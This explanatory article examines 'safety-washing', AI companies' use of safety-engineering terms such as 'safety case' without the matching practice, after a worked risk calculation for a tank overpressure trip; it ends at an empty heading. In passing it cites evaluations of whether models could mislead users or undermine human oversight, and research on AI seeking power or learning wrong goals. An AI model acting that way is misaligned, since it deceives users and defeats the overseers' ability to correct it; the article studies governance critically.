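# Safety-washing in AI companies: safety-engineering terms used without safety-engineering practice

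## What safety engineers mean by safety

Safety-washing means presenting a product or a company as safer than its practice warrants. In artificial intelligence, the charge is mostly about vocabulary. Developers describe their safeguards in terms from nuclear power, aviation and the process industries, and critics doubt that they also follow the practices those terms refer to. Safety engineering is the discipline of finding how a system could cause harm in use and reducing that risk to an accepted level. Safety engineers in these industries and in railways use the word "safe" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech.

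### Hazard, risk and acceptable risk

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm, meaning injury, death, or damage to property or the environment. *ALARP "at a glance"*, which Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), wrote for its new staff, gives the example of water on a staircase, which is a hazard because someone could slip on it. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, and a statement of risk needs both parts. "This solvent is dangerous" is therefore not a statement of risk, whereas "A worker in Great Britain has a yearly chance of less than one in 100,000 of dying in an accident at work" gives both a likelihood and a harm. Hazards and risks also call for different remedies. A handrail lowers the risk on the wet staircase but leaves the hazard in place, while mopping up the water removes the hazard.

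A safety-critical system is one whose failure could kill people or do significant damage to property or the environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies this standard definition to AI. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) gives the dominant industry definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, and adds that safety depends on context. A forklift truck may be safe in a warehouse with trained drivers and unsafe in a school playground, so an engineer who calls something safe has to state the use and the environment.

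To call a risk "unacceptable", someone must decide how much risk to accept. Engineers express that decision as a risk threshold, which *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) defines as the level of exposure above which someone must act. Who sets the threshold, and how, is partly a political matter.

British law adds a duty to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The owner of the danger weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may decline a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because a measure can be compulsory even when its calculated costs exceed its benefits. HSE gives two extreme examples: spending a million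 pounds to spare five employees bruised knees, which is grossly disproportionate, and spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people, which plainly is not. Most cases lie between these, and no formula settles them. Inspectors usually compare a site with recognised good practice. Where a technology is too new to have any, they work from first principles and still presume that the owner should take the further measure.

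ALARP allows some risk to remain. HSE tells its staff that harm will sometimes happen at a site where the owner did everything the law required, and calls this "an uncomfortable thought for many people". *System Safety*, by Fairley, Pyster and Squires, quotes the American military's definition of system safety, which also aims for acceptable risk within the limits of effectiveness, time and cost.

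### An overpressure trip, step by step

The usual sequence is to identify hazards, estimate the risk, set a threshold, design controls, show that the controls meet the threshold, and keep watch once the system is running. Beedle (2020), in *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA*, works through most of it on a single tank. (LOPA, layer of protection analysis, is a method for estimating how often an accident will get past every safeguard.)

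A pump feeds hydrocarbon liquid into the tank. If the liquid fills it completely, the pump can drive the pressure to 1.6 times the design pressure. The tank may then rupture and release liquid that flashes into vapour, and if the vapour ignites, the fire could kill a worker. Teams have several techniques for finding such scenarios:

- Fault tree analysis starts from the unwanted event and works backwards to every realistic combination of faults that could produce it, as NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* describes.
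- Failure modes and effects analysis starts from each component and traces what follows when that component fails.
- System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, set out, also looks for unsafe interactions among components that are all working.

The company in Beedle's example tolerates one death from this event in a million years, a figure entered at the top of the worksheet before any calculation. The worksheet then lists the causes. The automatic level controller fails dangerously about 0.1 times a year. Operators also fill the tank by hand twice a year, with a one-in-ten chance of a mistake each time, or 0.2 mistakes a year.

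Some safeguards already exist. A relief valve fails to open once in a hundred demands. An alarm and a separate pressure controller each fail one time in ten, but both run on the same control system as the level controller. If the level controller is what failed, the analyst gives them no credit, since they may have failed with it. Finally, a worker is near the tank only a tenth of the time in normal running, but always during a manual fill. Multiplying along each path gives:

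- Controller failure: 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 deaths a year
- Operator mistake: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.00002 deaths a year

The total is 0.00012 deaths a year, or about one death in 8,000 years, which is 120 times the target of 0.000001. To meet the target, the plant needs a trip, an automatic device that senses high pressure and opens a vent. The trip must fail on no more than 0.000001 ÷ 0.00012 = 0.0083 of demands, or about one in 120.

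The cheapest remedy, one of the alternatives Beedle listed, was to fit the pump with a smaller impeller so that it could not reach a pressure that would burst the tank. That removes the hazard, and with it the need for a better trip. Safety engineers prefer to eliminate hazards first and add protective devices afterwards. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, rank redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most expensive approaches, partly because each addition can go wrong in its own way. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

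If the plant keeps the trip, its engineers must check it in two ways. In verification, they check whether the trip meets its specification, including whether the valve opens at the stated pressure, opens fast enough, and fails rarely enough. In validation, they check whether that specification was right for this tank in this plant. If the designer sized the vent for gas and the tank fills with liquid, the tank can burst even though the trip can pass every verification test.

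*SIL Calculations* (2024), training material from The 61508 Association, a cross-industry safety group, shows how to calculate the failure figure for a similar device. A valve that fails undetected stays failed until somebody tests it. If such failures occur at a rate λ and tests come at intervals of T, a failed valve is out of action for T/2 on average, so the probability of failing on demand is about λT/2. The valve assembly in the example fails this way 2.1 times per million hours. With yearly tests, its probability of failing on demand is about 0.009, slightly too high for Beedle's tank. Testing every six months would reduce it to about 0.005.

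The Association's design uses two valves, either of which is enough, and three pressure sensors, of which two must agree. The device fails about once in 777 demands. Some causes disable both valves at once, and the pair would do nearly ten times better if the valves failed independently. For the same hardware, a larger allowance for shared causes among the sensors changes the estimate to once in 717 demands. Allowing as well for imperfect tests (the valve test catches 85% of the hidden faults) changes it to once in 295.

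The claim that the trip is good enough holds only while people keep testing it. Operators also compare the estimates with experience. Beedle questioned plant teams and looked at how often their trips had been needed, and found that the conventional figure of 0.1 failures a year for a controller was on the high side. The team returns to the hazard analysis when the plant gets a new pump or handles a different liquid. ABB's outline of the safety lifecycle runs from first concept to modification and decommissioning.

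The final number is still an estimate. When Beedle repeated the tank calculation under progressively less cautious assumptions about independence, human error and equipment failure, the predicted frequency of a death fell by a factor of 4,000. Readers can learn very little from such a figure without its assumptions. But the worksheet records every assumption before an accident happens, so a colleague or a regulator can dispute it.

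### Safety integrity levels

A failure probability of 0.0083 puts the tank's trip in the band that engineers call SIL 2. A safety integrity level (SIL) is a graded requirement, from 1 to 4, on how rarely a safety function may fail when it is needed. The scheme belongs to IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. For functions that act only on demand, The 61508 Association gives these bands:

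| SIL | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk-reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The risk-reduction factor is one divided by the failure probability. For functions that run continuously, a parallel scale uses failures per hour, as Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* explains.

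Engineers derive a safety integrity level (SIL) from a risk assessment. If Beedle's company had accepted one death in 100,000 years, the same trip on the same tank would have needed only SIL 1. A SIL also applies to a particular safety function, so engineers must first define what that function has to do. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* distinguishes what a safety function must do from how likely it must be to do it satisfactorily.

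A system needs more than a low failure rate to qualify for a SIL. ABB, which sells safety systems, tells its customers that the evidence is "far more than a quantitative exercise". They must also satisfy architectural constraints, which limit how much the design may depend on any single part, and show systematic capability, meaning that the development process was disciplined enough to keep out mistakes in specification, design and software. A low failure rate can't rule out such mistakes. Unlike wear in a valve, a software bug is present in every copy of the program, and it has no effect until the conditions that trigger it arise. Even ten thousand runs without a failure are therefore little evidence of how the program will behave in conditions that didn't occur during those runs.

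### Why a reliable system can be unsafe

Engineers define reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. In *Engineering a Safer World*, the engineer Nancy Leveson argues that reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Her best-known example is the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded, which was expected. Its software treated signals from the legs as a sign of touchdown, as its specification required, and shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. Neither the legs nor the software had failed, but the software's requirements did not mention the spurious signals.

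Safeguards can cause the same trouble. Aircraft software blocks the thrust reversers, which slow a plane after landing, until sensors indicate that the plane is on the ground. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev that touched down so softly in a crosswind at Moscow in 2012 that the switches on its wheels did not register the landing. The software kept the reversers locked, as its designers had specified. The pilots, expecting the reversers to deploy as usual, applied high engine power, and the plane accelerated off the runway into a highway embankment.

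A whole system can also be reliable but unsafe. A chemical plant may make its product without interruption while leaking poison into the neighbourhood. Increasing reliability can even reduce safety. A stronger tank bursts less often, but at a higher pressure and with more damage. Conversely, an automatic shutdown that stops a plant several times a year for no reason is unreliable but may be safe.

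Leveson's slogan needs some care, because the relief valve on Beedle's tank still has to be reliable. Leveson and Thomas accept that analysing a system part by part worked well enough for older electromechanical equipment, where accidents mostly began with something breaking. They object to relying on it for systems full of software, where the parts interact in ways that no one planned.

"Failure" also has no meaning without a requirement. *Engineering a Safer World* points out that if nobody has specified or assumed what a component should do, any behaviour is acceptable and the component cannot fail.

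It is hard to specify what a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is supposed to do. An engineer can state the job of a pressure trip in one sentence, but people use the same language model to write code, answer medical questions and operate other software, and no full specification covers all of those uses. The model can also answer the same question differently on different occasions. Fearnley and Habli contrast such systems with nuclear plants, whose boundaries and causes of failure engineers could specify well, and Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI developers seldom state a precise intended use. Until someone does, it is unclear what would count as a demand on the system or as a failure, so no one can calculate a probability of failure on demand. Feakins and colleagues expect many of the quantitative methods to work poorly here. They still think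 much of the sequence applies, because a developer can name the hazards of a given deployment, remove those it can, reduce the others, and record what risk is left and who accepted it.

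## What counts as safety-washing

A developer is safety-washing if it uses a term that leads its audience to believe it has done safety work that it has not done. Whether a term misleads in this way depends partly on what the audience understands by it. Suppose an AI developer announces a "safety case" for a new model, but the document is only a summary of test scores. In the nuclear industry, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A nuclear inspector who reads the announcement will wrongly believe that the developer has made such an argument. A customer who has never heard of safety cases may believe only that somebody tested the model, which is true.

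### From greenwashing to safety-washing

The older term, greenwashing, describes companies that make themselves or their products look better for the environment than they are. Jay Westerveld coined it with hotel notices in mind that ask guests to reuse their towels, which also lowers the laundry bill. AI ethics later had its own version, ethics-washing. *Trust in AI* (2024), a review of research on that subject, describes this as overstating the role of ethics in a company's policies, culture and advertising to escape regulation and reassure customers.

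Scholl (2022) proposed the term for AI in *Safetywashing*, a short post on the internet forum LessWrong. He compared the practice to the oil company Chevron's promotion of its two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California. Chevron spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. (Scholl took this from a book hostile to the company and warned that the book might be misleading too.) His AI example was a start-up that planned to train models to use every API (an interface through which one program operates another) in the world. The start-up called this the "safest path to general intelligence" because, as Scholl understood it, the work would gather feedback about what people want. He guessed that the project would do more harm than good, though he knew only what was on the start-up's website.

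Scholl had searched for "safety-washing" before posting and found little. But a reader replied that the term had been familiar among people working on AI ethics in 2018, mostly in Twitter conversations.

In *Beware safety-washing*, Vaintrob (2023) wrote that a company safety-washes if it misleads people into thinking that its products are safe or that safety is a big priority for it. For example, it might choose the most convenient approach to safety, or publicise a safety team that has little power. Vaintrob worried that such publicity would lead people to work for harmful companies or fund them. Companies that could get credit for safety with so little effort would also have less reason to do the work.

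In November 2023, Britain hosted political leaders and technology companies at Bletchley Park for a summit on AI safety. In *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology objected that the safety methods AI companies develop in-house "have little to do with actual safety engineering". He argued that OpenAI's "superalignment" team, for instance, was trying to make a model's output more acceptable and reliable, whereas harm arises from the way a model interacts with people and other systems. Dobbe wanted governments to start from the safety methods used in nuclear power and aviation.

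Part of his case is hard to test. He calls a safe frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) an oxymoron, because nobody can say what such a complex and flexible program should and should not do. If he is right, any claim that such a model is safe is safety-washing, whatever work the company has done.

These critics have different complaints. Scholl's start-up was presenting work on capability as work on safety, where capability means what a model can do. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) make a similar complaint about benchmarks, the standard tests for models, in *Safetywashing*, a paper with the same title as Scholl's post. They object when gains in capability pass for progress in safety. Dobbe's complaint is about missing engineering practice, and it could apply to a company that has never confused capability with safety.

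The critics also disagree about what safety is. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) studies in detail how company documents construct the word. Vaintrob was mainly concerned that powerful AI might kill everyone, and one of her examples of safety-washing is a company that talks about safety when it means a model free of bias and hate. Dobbe makes nearly the opposite accusation, that talk of future catastrophe distracts from well-documented harms AI systems already cause. One of Vaintrob's readers objected that anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions, whereas nobody knows the right approach to AI safety, so the term "safety-washing" might become a "bludgeon" against people with other views. Vaintrob replied that the right approach to climate or humane farming was not so clear either, but she accepted that the danger was real.

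This objection largely does not apply to borrowed engineering terms. People don't have to agree on the right approach to AI safety to find out whether a company that says "safety case" has written a structured argument about a stated use.

### The safety revisionism thesis

Khlaaf and Myers West give the fullest version of the complaint about borrowed terms. They accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", by which they mean replacing established safety methods and terms with ill-defined alternatives. They write mainly about military systems, where the people most exposed are "duty holders", the officials responsible for managing a risk. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

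1. By using a term such as "safety case" or "red-teaming" (in security, a staged attack that tests an organization's defences), a company signals that it complies with the established practice behind the term.
2. What the company does falls short of that practice.
3. Duty holders and others rely on the signal.
4. Therefore the company's use of the term misleads them, and they may approve systems that have only "a veneer of safety".

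The first premise is well supported for safety cases. Feakins and colleagues quote two papers that helped bring the term into AI, and both justify it by its record in other fields. One cites six British industries, and the other cites nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles. But the second passage also includes the caveat that there is "still little clarity" about what a safety case for frontier AI would look like, so anyone who reads that far has been warned. The audience also matters. In a bid for a defence contract, where officials may use a safety case as the basis for approval, using the term comes close to claiming compliance, but in a public blog post it may not imply anything so definite. Khlaaf and Myers West tie this part of their argument to defence and national security.

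The broadest evidence for the second premise comes from Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores twelve companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks from their most capable models, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

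The scores measure commitments on paper, so a company may do more or less than its policy promises. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. That explanation fits some gaps better than others. Estimating the chance that a model will help someone build a biological weapon may require methods that do not exist yet. Appointing a senior executive for risk and setting up internal audit require no new science, yet the median score for the risk executive criterion was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

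A low score against aviation safety standards is a sign of safety-washing only if the company led people to think it met those standards. A plainly worded policy that promises little can be inadequate without misleading anyone.

Khlaaf and Myers West assert the third premise without measuring it, and the other evidence is indirect. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, argue that companies made their safety claims acceptable through practices built on tools such as red-teaming, even though these tools cannot deliver the guarantees people want. That fits the premise, but it is an interpretation of how trust arose, not a measurement of anyone's beliefs.

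Experiments on how people respond to AI claims have had mixed results. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) found that an "AI-assisted" label could raise users' expectations of a product without improving their performance. But when Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-washing*, tested false claims about companies' use of AI on 401 people, false boasts had no effect on attitudes or intention to buy, though people judged false denials more harshly than honest ones. Neither experiment used a safety term or involved an official deciding whether to approve a system. Such an official might be easier to mislead than a consumer, because the term means more to her, or harder, because she will ask to see the document it refers to.

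The thesis is therefore most defensible as the modest claim that misused terms *can* mislead duty holders, though how often they do so is an open question.

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) object to using safety engineering as the standard. In *What Is AI Safety?*, they argue that the field should include all research aimed at reducing harm from AI, whatever its methods. In their view, making it a branch of safety engineering would exclude, for example, theoretical work on whether intelligent machines would have reasons to seek power. It would also allow another form of safety-washing, because a developer could profess its commitment to safety while ignoring research that does not count as engineering. That includes work on harms from autonomous AI, which they say have no analogue in traditional safety engineering. They see a similar danger in limiting "safety" to future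 catastrophes, because a developer could then talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

This is a good argument against letting engineers alone decide what "safety" means. It is a much weaker defense of a company that uses the term "safety case", because engineers defined that term and the company is relying on the reputation they gave it.

### Falsehood, metaphor, ignorance and aspiration

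Safety-washing can consist entirely of true sentences, because the false part is what the reader infers from a safety-engineering term. (Whether the law treats that inference as deception is a separate matter.) This distinguishes it from an outright lie, such as claiming that outside experts tested a model for six weeks when nobody did. Anyone with the records could disprove that claim without knowing any safety engineering. Safety-washing also differs from open metaphor. A company that says it keeps its model "on a short leash" has claimed very little, since the phrase doesn't refer to any engineering standard.

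Honest ignorance is harder to distinguish from safety-washing. Khlaaf made a milder version of the complaint in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), two years before the paper on revisionism. She warned that misused terms could "provide a false sense of safety", but she blamed silos between research communities and the unwritten knowledge of safety practitioners. One of her examples is failure modes and effects analysis, which engineers developed for hardware. The researchers who proposed it for machine learning had overlooked that, unlike worn parts, software does not fail at random. Someone can make that mistake in good faith and still mislead readers who trust the result about what it shows.

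Companies also describe themselves as they hope to become. *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2013), an article on corporate social responsibility, named this practice and partly defended it, arguing that a gap between words and action can stimulate improvement. *Talk-action Dynamics* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2021) defines aspirational talk as an organization's description of itself that its current practice cannot yet live up to. Such talk can have effects the company did not want. The oil company BP's slogan "Beyond Petroleum" inspired many parodies and increased the pressure on BP to phase out fossil fuels.

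Organizational researchers call a gap between official policy and daily practice "decoupling". Some regard it as natural, or even unavoidable, when outsiders make conflicting demands, since one department can begin on a policy before the rest of the organization follows. Writers on corporate responsibility often call the same behaviour greenwashing. Christensen and colleagues also describe a less innocent practice, in which a company in a new field, where the public knows little, may adopt a term such as "transparency" early and try to make its own definition the common standard. This is very close to what Khlaaf and Myers West say AI developers are doing.

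The grammar of a claim helps distinguish aspiration from safety-washing. A developer that writes "we aim to have a safety case by next year" is telling readers that it does not have one now. But developers often state aspirations in the present tense, as if they had already achieved them. Christensen and colleagues call these statements "productive idealizations" because they omit the difference between what is claimed and what is currently true. For example, "we take a safety-case approach" is too vague to show whether the developer has a safety case.

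The defence of aspirational talk also assumes that somebody will hold the company to its words, and the record in AI is not encouraging. Using its dashboard of changes to AI companies' safety policies and breaches of them, the Midas Project found in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies seemed to set commitments aside when they conflicted with releasing a model. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that most used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development. However, neither group could have noticed this if the companies had published nothing. California allows fines of up to a million dollars when a large developer violates its own published policy, though it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

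### Whether intent matters

Scholl thought the central examples of greenwashing involve deception, but he was sure sincere people had put up some of the hotel signs. Vaintrob cites a classification of "ethics washers" that ranges from the ignorant to the brazen liar, with people who stretch good motives or spin the truth in between. Khlaaf and Myers West are not quite consistent about intent. They say AI developers may be weakening safety principles "purposely or inadvertently", but elsewhere they write of misused terms "intended to signal compliance". Computer Says Maybe, which interviewed Khlaaf for its podcast series *Computer Says Kill*, writes more bluntly that the industry is working to "redefine and shrink" her field.

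A spokesperson's state of mind is hard to establish, which is a practical reason not to require intent, and Christensen and colleagues set sincerity aside in their analysis for this reason. A corporate statement may also have several authors. For example, an engineer writes that the team "reviewed the main hazards", someone in marketing changes this to "a comprehensive hazard analysis", and a lawyer who knows nothing about hazard analysis approves it. Perhaps none of them meant to deceive anyone, but a buyer who relies on the statement is as badly off as if they had.

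Still, "safety-washing" is an accusation, and it should require at least carelessness, because otherwise every slip would count as misconduct. The charge is fair if the company knew what its audience would take the term to mean, or could easily have found out. A developer that employs safety engineers can ask them, and one that sells to armed forces can read the standards those forces use. A company also can't plead ignorance after a critic has explained the problem to it.

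### Three hard cases

An engineer might write in a system card, the document a company publishes with a model to report its tests and risks, that her team carried out a failure modes and effects analysis. She has read a paper recommending the technique and thinks her team used it, but the team only spent an afternoon listing bad answers the model might give. Her mistake is honest, but it will mislead readers who know the technique, because they will assume the team went through the system component by component.

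Whether the company is safety-washing depends on what it knew and how it responds to complaints. If a safety engineer on its staff saw the draft and let the sentence through, the charge is fair from the start. If nobody at the company could have been expected to spot the error, it should get the chance to change the wording or do the analysis. If it does neither after a complaint, it is safety-washing from then on.

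A true claim can mislead without misusing a technical term. Chevron's preserve and its butterflies are real, for example. Suppose an AI company truthfully announces that forty outside experts red-teamed its model and that it fixed every problem they found. But the experts had two days, worked on an earlier version, and could not test the model with the web access that customers get. Readers will probably believe that experts examined the product on sale. The announcement is safety-washing even though the company could defend each sentence in it.

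An omission counts as safety-washing if readers would have thought the product less safe had they known the missing fact, such as that the experts had tested a different version. Omission alone is not enough, since every announcement leaves something out.

Redefinition in a footnote is the hardest of these cases to judge, because a new field has to adapt old terms, and readers have little ground to complain about a meaning that is stated plainly. Suppose a company's headline announces a safety case, and a footnote on page 40 defines "safety case" as a summary of test results. A regulator who reads the footnote will know what the company means, but a customer who reads only the headline will not, and the company can easily foresee that most customers will read no further.

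Redefining a term can shape what people believe even when it is done openly. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recalls that the American car industry once promoted safety under the motto "Engineering, Education, and Enforcement". Education and enforcement were about drivers, and engineering meant the design of roads. This left out the design of cars, which the industry controlled, and the campaigner Ralph Nader had to argue for including it. Khlaaf and Myers West see something similar in Google DeepMind's safety framework, which refers to setting a target on the basis of a safety case. In engineering, a safety case shows that a system meets a target already set. An official who hears only that the company uses safety cases would miss this difference, even though DeepMind published its wording and a careful reader who knows the engineering meaning could notice it.

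One way to judge such a redefinition is to put it in the headline in place of the term. If "We have written a summary of our test results" would have reassured the same readers just as much, the redefinition did no harm. Otherwise, the reassurance came from the term's meaning in nuclear power and aviation, a meaning the company disclaimed in the footnote.

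## How AI companies use the word safety

An outsider can check whether a company that says "safety case" has written one, but "safety" is harder to check because it is both an everyday word and an engineering term. A company that calls its model safe might mean that the risk of harm is acceptable in a stated use, or only that the model rarely produces offensive text. In a study for the April 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, De and colleagues read 75 public documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to see how the companies use the word.

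### What the companies write

The researchers chose the three companies using chatbot market-share figures. They used Google to search each company's website for pages containing at least one of seven words: harm, trust, safety, transparency, accountability, mitigation and responsibility. They took the top 25 results for each company, checked them for relevance, and finished collecting documents by July 2025. Just over half of the documents were blog-style updates, and most of the rest were opinion pieces.

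The researchers used critical discourse analysis, which examines how the wording of a text gives some people authority and makes particular arrangements seem normal. Two of them developed a set of labels, such as "Developer Responsibility" and "Cautious Innovation", and tested them separately on samples of the documents. One of the two then labelled the whole collection.

The companies wrote at length about responsibility and assigned it to many parties. OpenAI pointed to its committees and expert advisers. Google called companies and developers the front line against bad actors, asked for guidance from governments and civil society, and made users partly responsible through its usage rules. None of this established who would be accountable, which De and colleagues take to mean answering for harm that has already happened. When Google discussed legal liability, it advised governments to be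 cautious because the wrong rules might "place unfair blame, stifle innovation, or even reduce safety".

Under British workplace law, the owner of a danger must justify leaving out a precaution. Sharing responsibility with users can weaken that kind of duty. Dobbe (2025) makes this objection to the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts, in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*. The report covers malfunctions that cause harm the user did not intend. Dobbe argues that developers can foresee the harm once they know about a type of malfunction, whereas ordinary users usually can't spot the fault.

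All three companies also described safety as work that never ends. OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", and that it releases systems gradually and improves them as it learns from their use. Anthropic called its approach "still evolving", and Google said it would monitor systems after release. De and colleagues think this gives the companies room to fail, since they have said in advance that AI is unpredictable.

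Nobody can foresee every use of a general chatbot, so some learning has to happen after release, just as engineers keep testing a pressure trip for as long as the plant runs. But the engineers have also decided beforehand how often they will tolerate a death, so a bad test result can show that the plant is not safe enough to run. Without such a limit, a company can keep learning and improving for years and never get a result that shows it should stop.

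The clearest comparison with older industries comes from Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024), a blog post about testing whether models could mislead users or undermine human oversight. It opens by describing radiation monitoring and site inspections at nuclear power stations and flight tests of new aircraft. The post continues, "It's no different for AI systems," and gives the example of testing whether a model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

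The comparison is fair if it means only that dangerous industries need testing, but "no different" claims too much because the results are used differently. Khlaaf and Myers West explain that aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements, and that no generic assessment covers every kind of vehicle. Anthropic's tests are part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company wrote for itself. Anthropic is open about this in the post, which refers to "our" policy.

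Google made a similar comparison more carefully. It wrote that researchers should work out documentation standards that would be enough to show due diligence, as in airline maintenance, which implies that such standards did not exist yet. Google also cited genetic engineering, in vitro fertilization and the Outer Space Treaty as precedents. De and colleagues argue that comparisons like these present AI as momentous but manageable, and the companies as heirs to earlier successes in governing technology. They also quote shorter comparisons, such as "nuclear incident monitoring", but these are weaker evidence because De and colleagues do not say which documents they come from.

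The study is interpretive, and the paper warns against generalizing from it. It covers only what the companies had published, so it can't show whether their practices are better or worse than those texts suggest. It also had no comparison group, and the public web pages of airlines and power companies may be just as vague about accountability, even though regulators hold those companies to account. Because the search terms did not include "hazard" or "safety case", the study can't show how often AI companies borrow terms from engineering. It does give good reason to think that the pages the public is most likely to find leave accountability unclear.

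### How the meaning spread

De and colleagues themselves use "safety" more broadly than engineers do, counting inclusion, equal access, transparency and accountability as parts of it. Such broad usage is now common. Fearnley and Habli explain it as concept creep, the psychologist Nick Haslam's 2016 term for the gradual widening of harm-related concepts. Bullying, for example, once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a child against a weaker one. The concept later expanded to include new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague at work, and milder behaviour, such as acts that were neither repeated nor intended.

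Safety engineers have traditionally worried about harm to human health, property and the environment, according to Fearnley and Habli. In AI, they argue, the concept of safety has widened to include social injustice and human extinction. Britain's AI Safety Institute counted a system's influence on democracy and its part in systemic discrimination as relevant to safety. The concept has also extended from severe psychological injury to milder effects on everyday wellbeing, including emotional dependence on a chatbot. Fearnley and Habli attribute much of this to the technology, which can cause kinds of harm that older machines could not. AI systems can screen job applications and keep lonely people company, for example.

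The main innocent explanation for the gap between how AI companies and engineers use the word "safety" is that the companies are following common usage. Most of Fearnley and Habli's examples of this usage come from governments, academics and charities, so a company that treats biased answers as a safety issue isn't necessarily trying to mislead anyone.

They see some benefits in the wider concept. A team that considers more kinds of harm is more likely to notice how risks combine. Developers also have to be more specific about which harms they mean. For example, a chatbot's developers might have to state whether its safety case covers misinformation, and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable.

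The wider concept of safety is overloaded. Fearnley and Habli quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who imagined the American workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination and keep laid-off workers in their jobs. The wider concept has also divided researchers into factions and, in the worst case, makes safety-washing easier. Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the change is progress overall.

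They argue from selected examples, without counting how usage changed over the years. They also compare the safety-engineering definition with how a partly separate community talks about AI, so some of the apparent creep in meaning may be two groups using one word differently. Either way, a company could have picked up the broad meaning in good faith.

More importantly, concept creep explains only part of the gap. It has widened what counts as harm but does not explain why a company would omit how much risk is acceptable and for what use. If anything, a longer list of harms gives a developer more risks to assess.

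Fearnley and Habli note that political actors sometimes broaden a concept on purpose to make a problem look more serious. A speaker can also exploit a broad concept by choosing the part that suits them. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, argues that the company's executives tied "safety" to catastrophic risks while deflecting attention from more immediate concerns such as job losses.

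### A property of a model or of a system in use

Dobbe wants AI developers to return to system safety engineering's idea of safety, in which nobody can judge the safety of a component on its own. For Dobbe, an AI system includes the model and its software, the people who operate the system, the people it affects and the rules they work under. The International AI Safety Report defines safety as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs", and its definition of a system leaves out the users. Dobbe replies that methods aimed at a model's outputs address only the model's reliability.

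Two of Dobbe's examples show that reliability and safety are different properties in AI. Facial recognition can work perfectly and still help malicious users persecute a minority. Weather models are sometimes wrong, but aviation uses them safely because fresh measurements correct the forecasts and pilots train for sudden changes. Dobbe therefore wants engineers to start with the setting, decide what must not happen there, and use that to work out what the model has to do. He thinks a simpler system that engineers can analyse may be the logical choice in many safety-critical settings.

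*AI Safety* (2026) takes a middle position and addresses safety at both levels, distinguishing failures in how a model interprets and pursues a goal from weaknesses in the surrounding software, permissions and oversight. It also lets engineers move the boundary of the system. They can study a model and its guardrails (limits on its inputs, outputs and actions) as one system, and later treat that system as part of a larger one. This seems reasonable as long as anyone who makes a safety claim says where the boundary is. Company documents are often unclear about this. De and colleagues found that these documents refer interchangeably to models and the platforms built on them.

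Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to the stronger proposal that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. They argue that the label adds nothing if it means only that both fields try to reduce harm. If it means that AI safety must use engineering methods, it excludes philosophical work on what it would mean to align AI with human values, and proposals to license models according to the computing power used to train them.

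Leveson's account of system safety, which Dobbe quotes, includes political processes, management attitudes, and the certification and licensing of critical systems, so licensing is not a convincing example. Some of the theoretical work might also fit that account, as early hazard identification. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves classify research on AI agents that learn the wrong goal as hazard identification.

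But Harding and Kirk-Giannini are mostly answering a different question from Dobbe. They ask which research belongs to the field, while Dobbe asks what someone has to show before calling a system safe. Experiments on cells in a dish are cancer research, but they don't prove that a new drug is safe for patients. Likewise, a theoretical paper on whether AI would seek power can be AI safety research without being evidence that any particular chatbot is safe. A company that accepts Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad view of the field still owes its customers the evidence an engineer would require when it calls a product safe.

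### Whether steering a model controls a hazard

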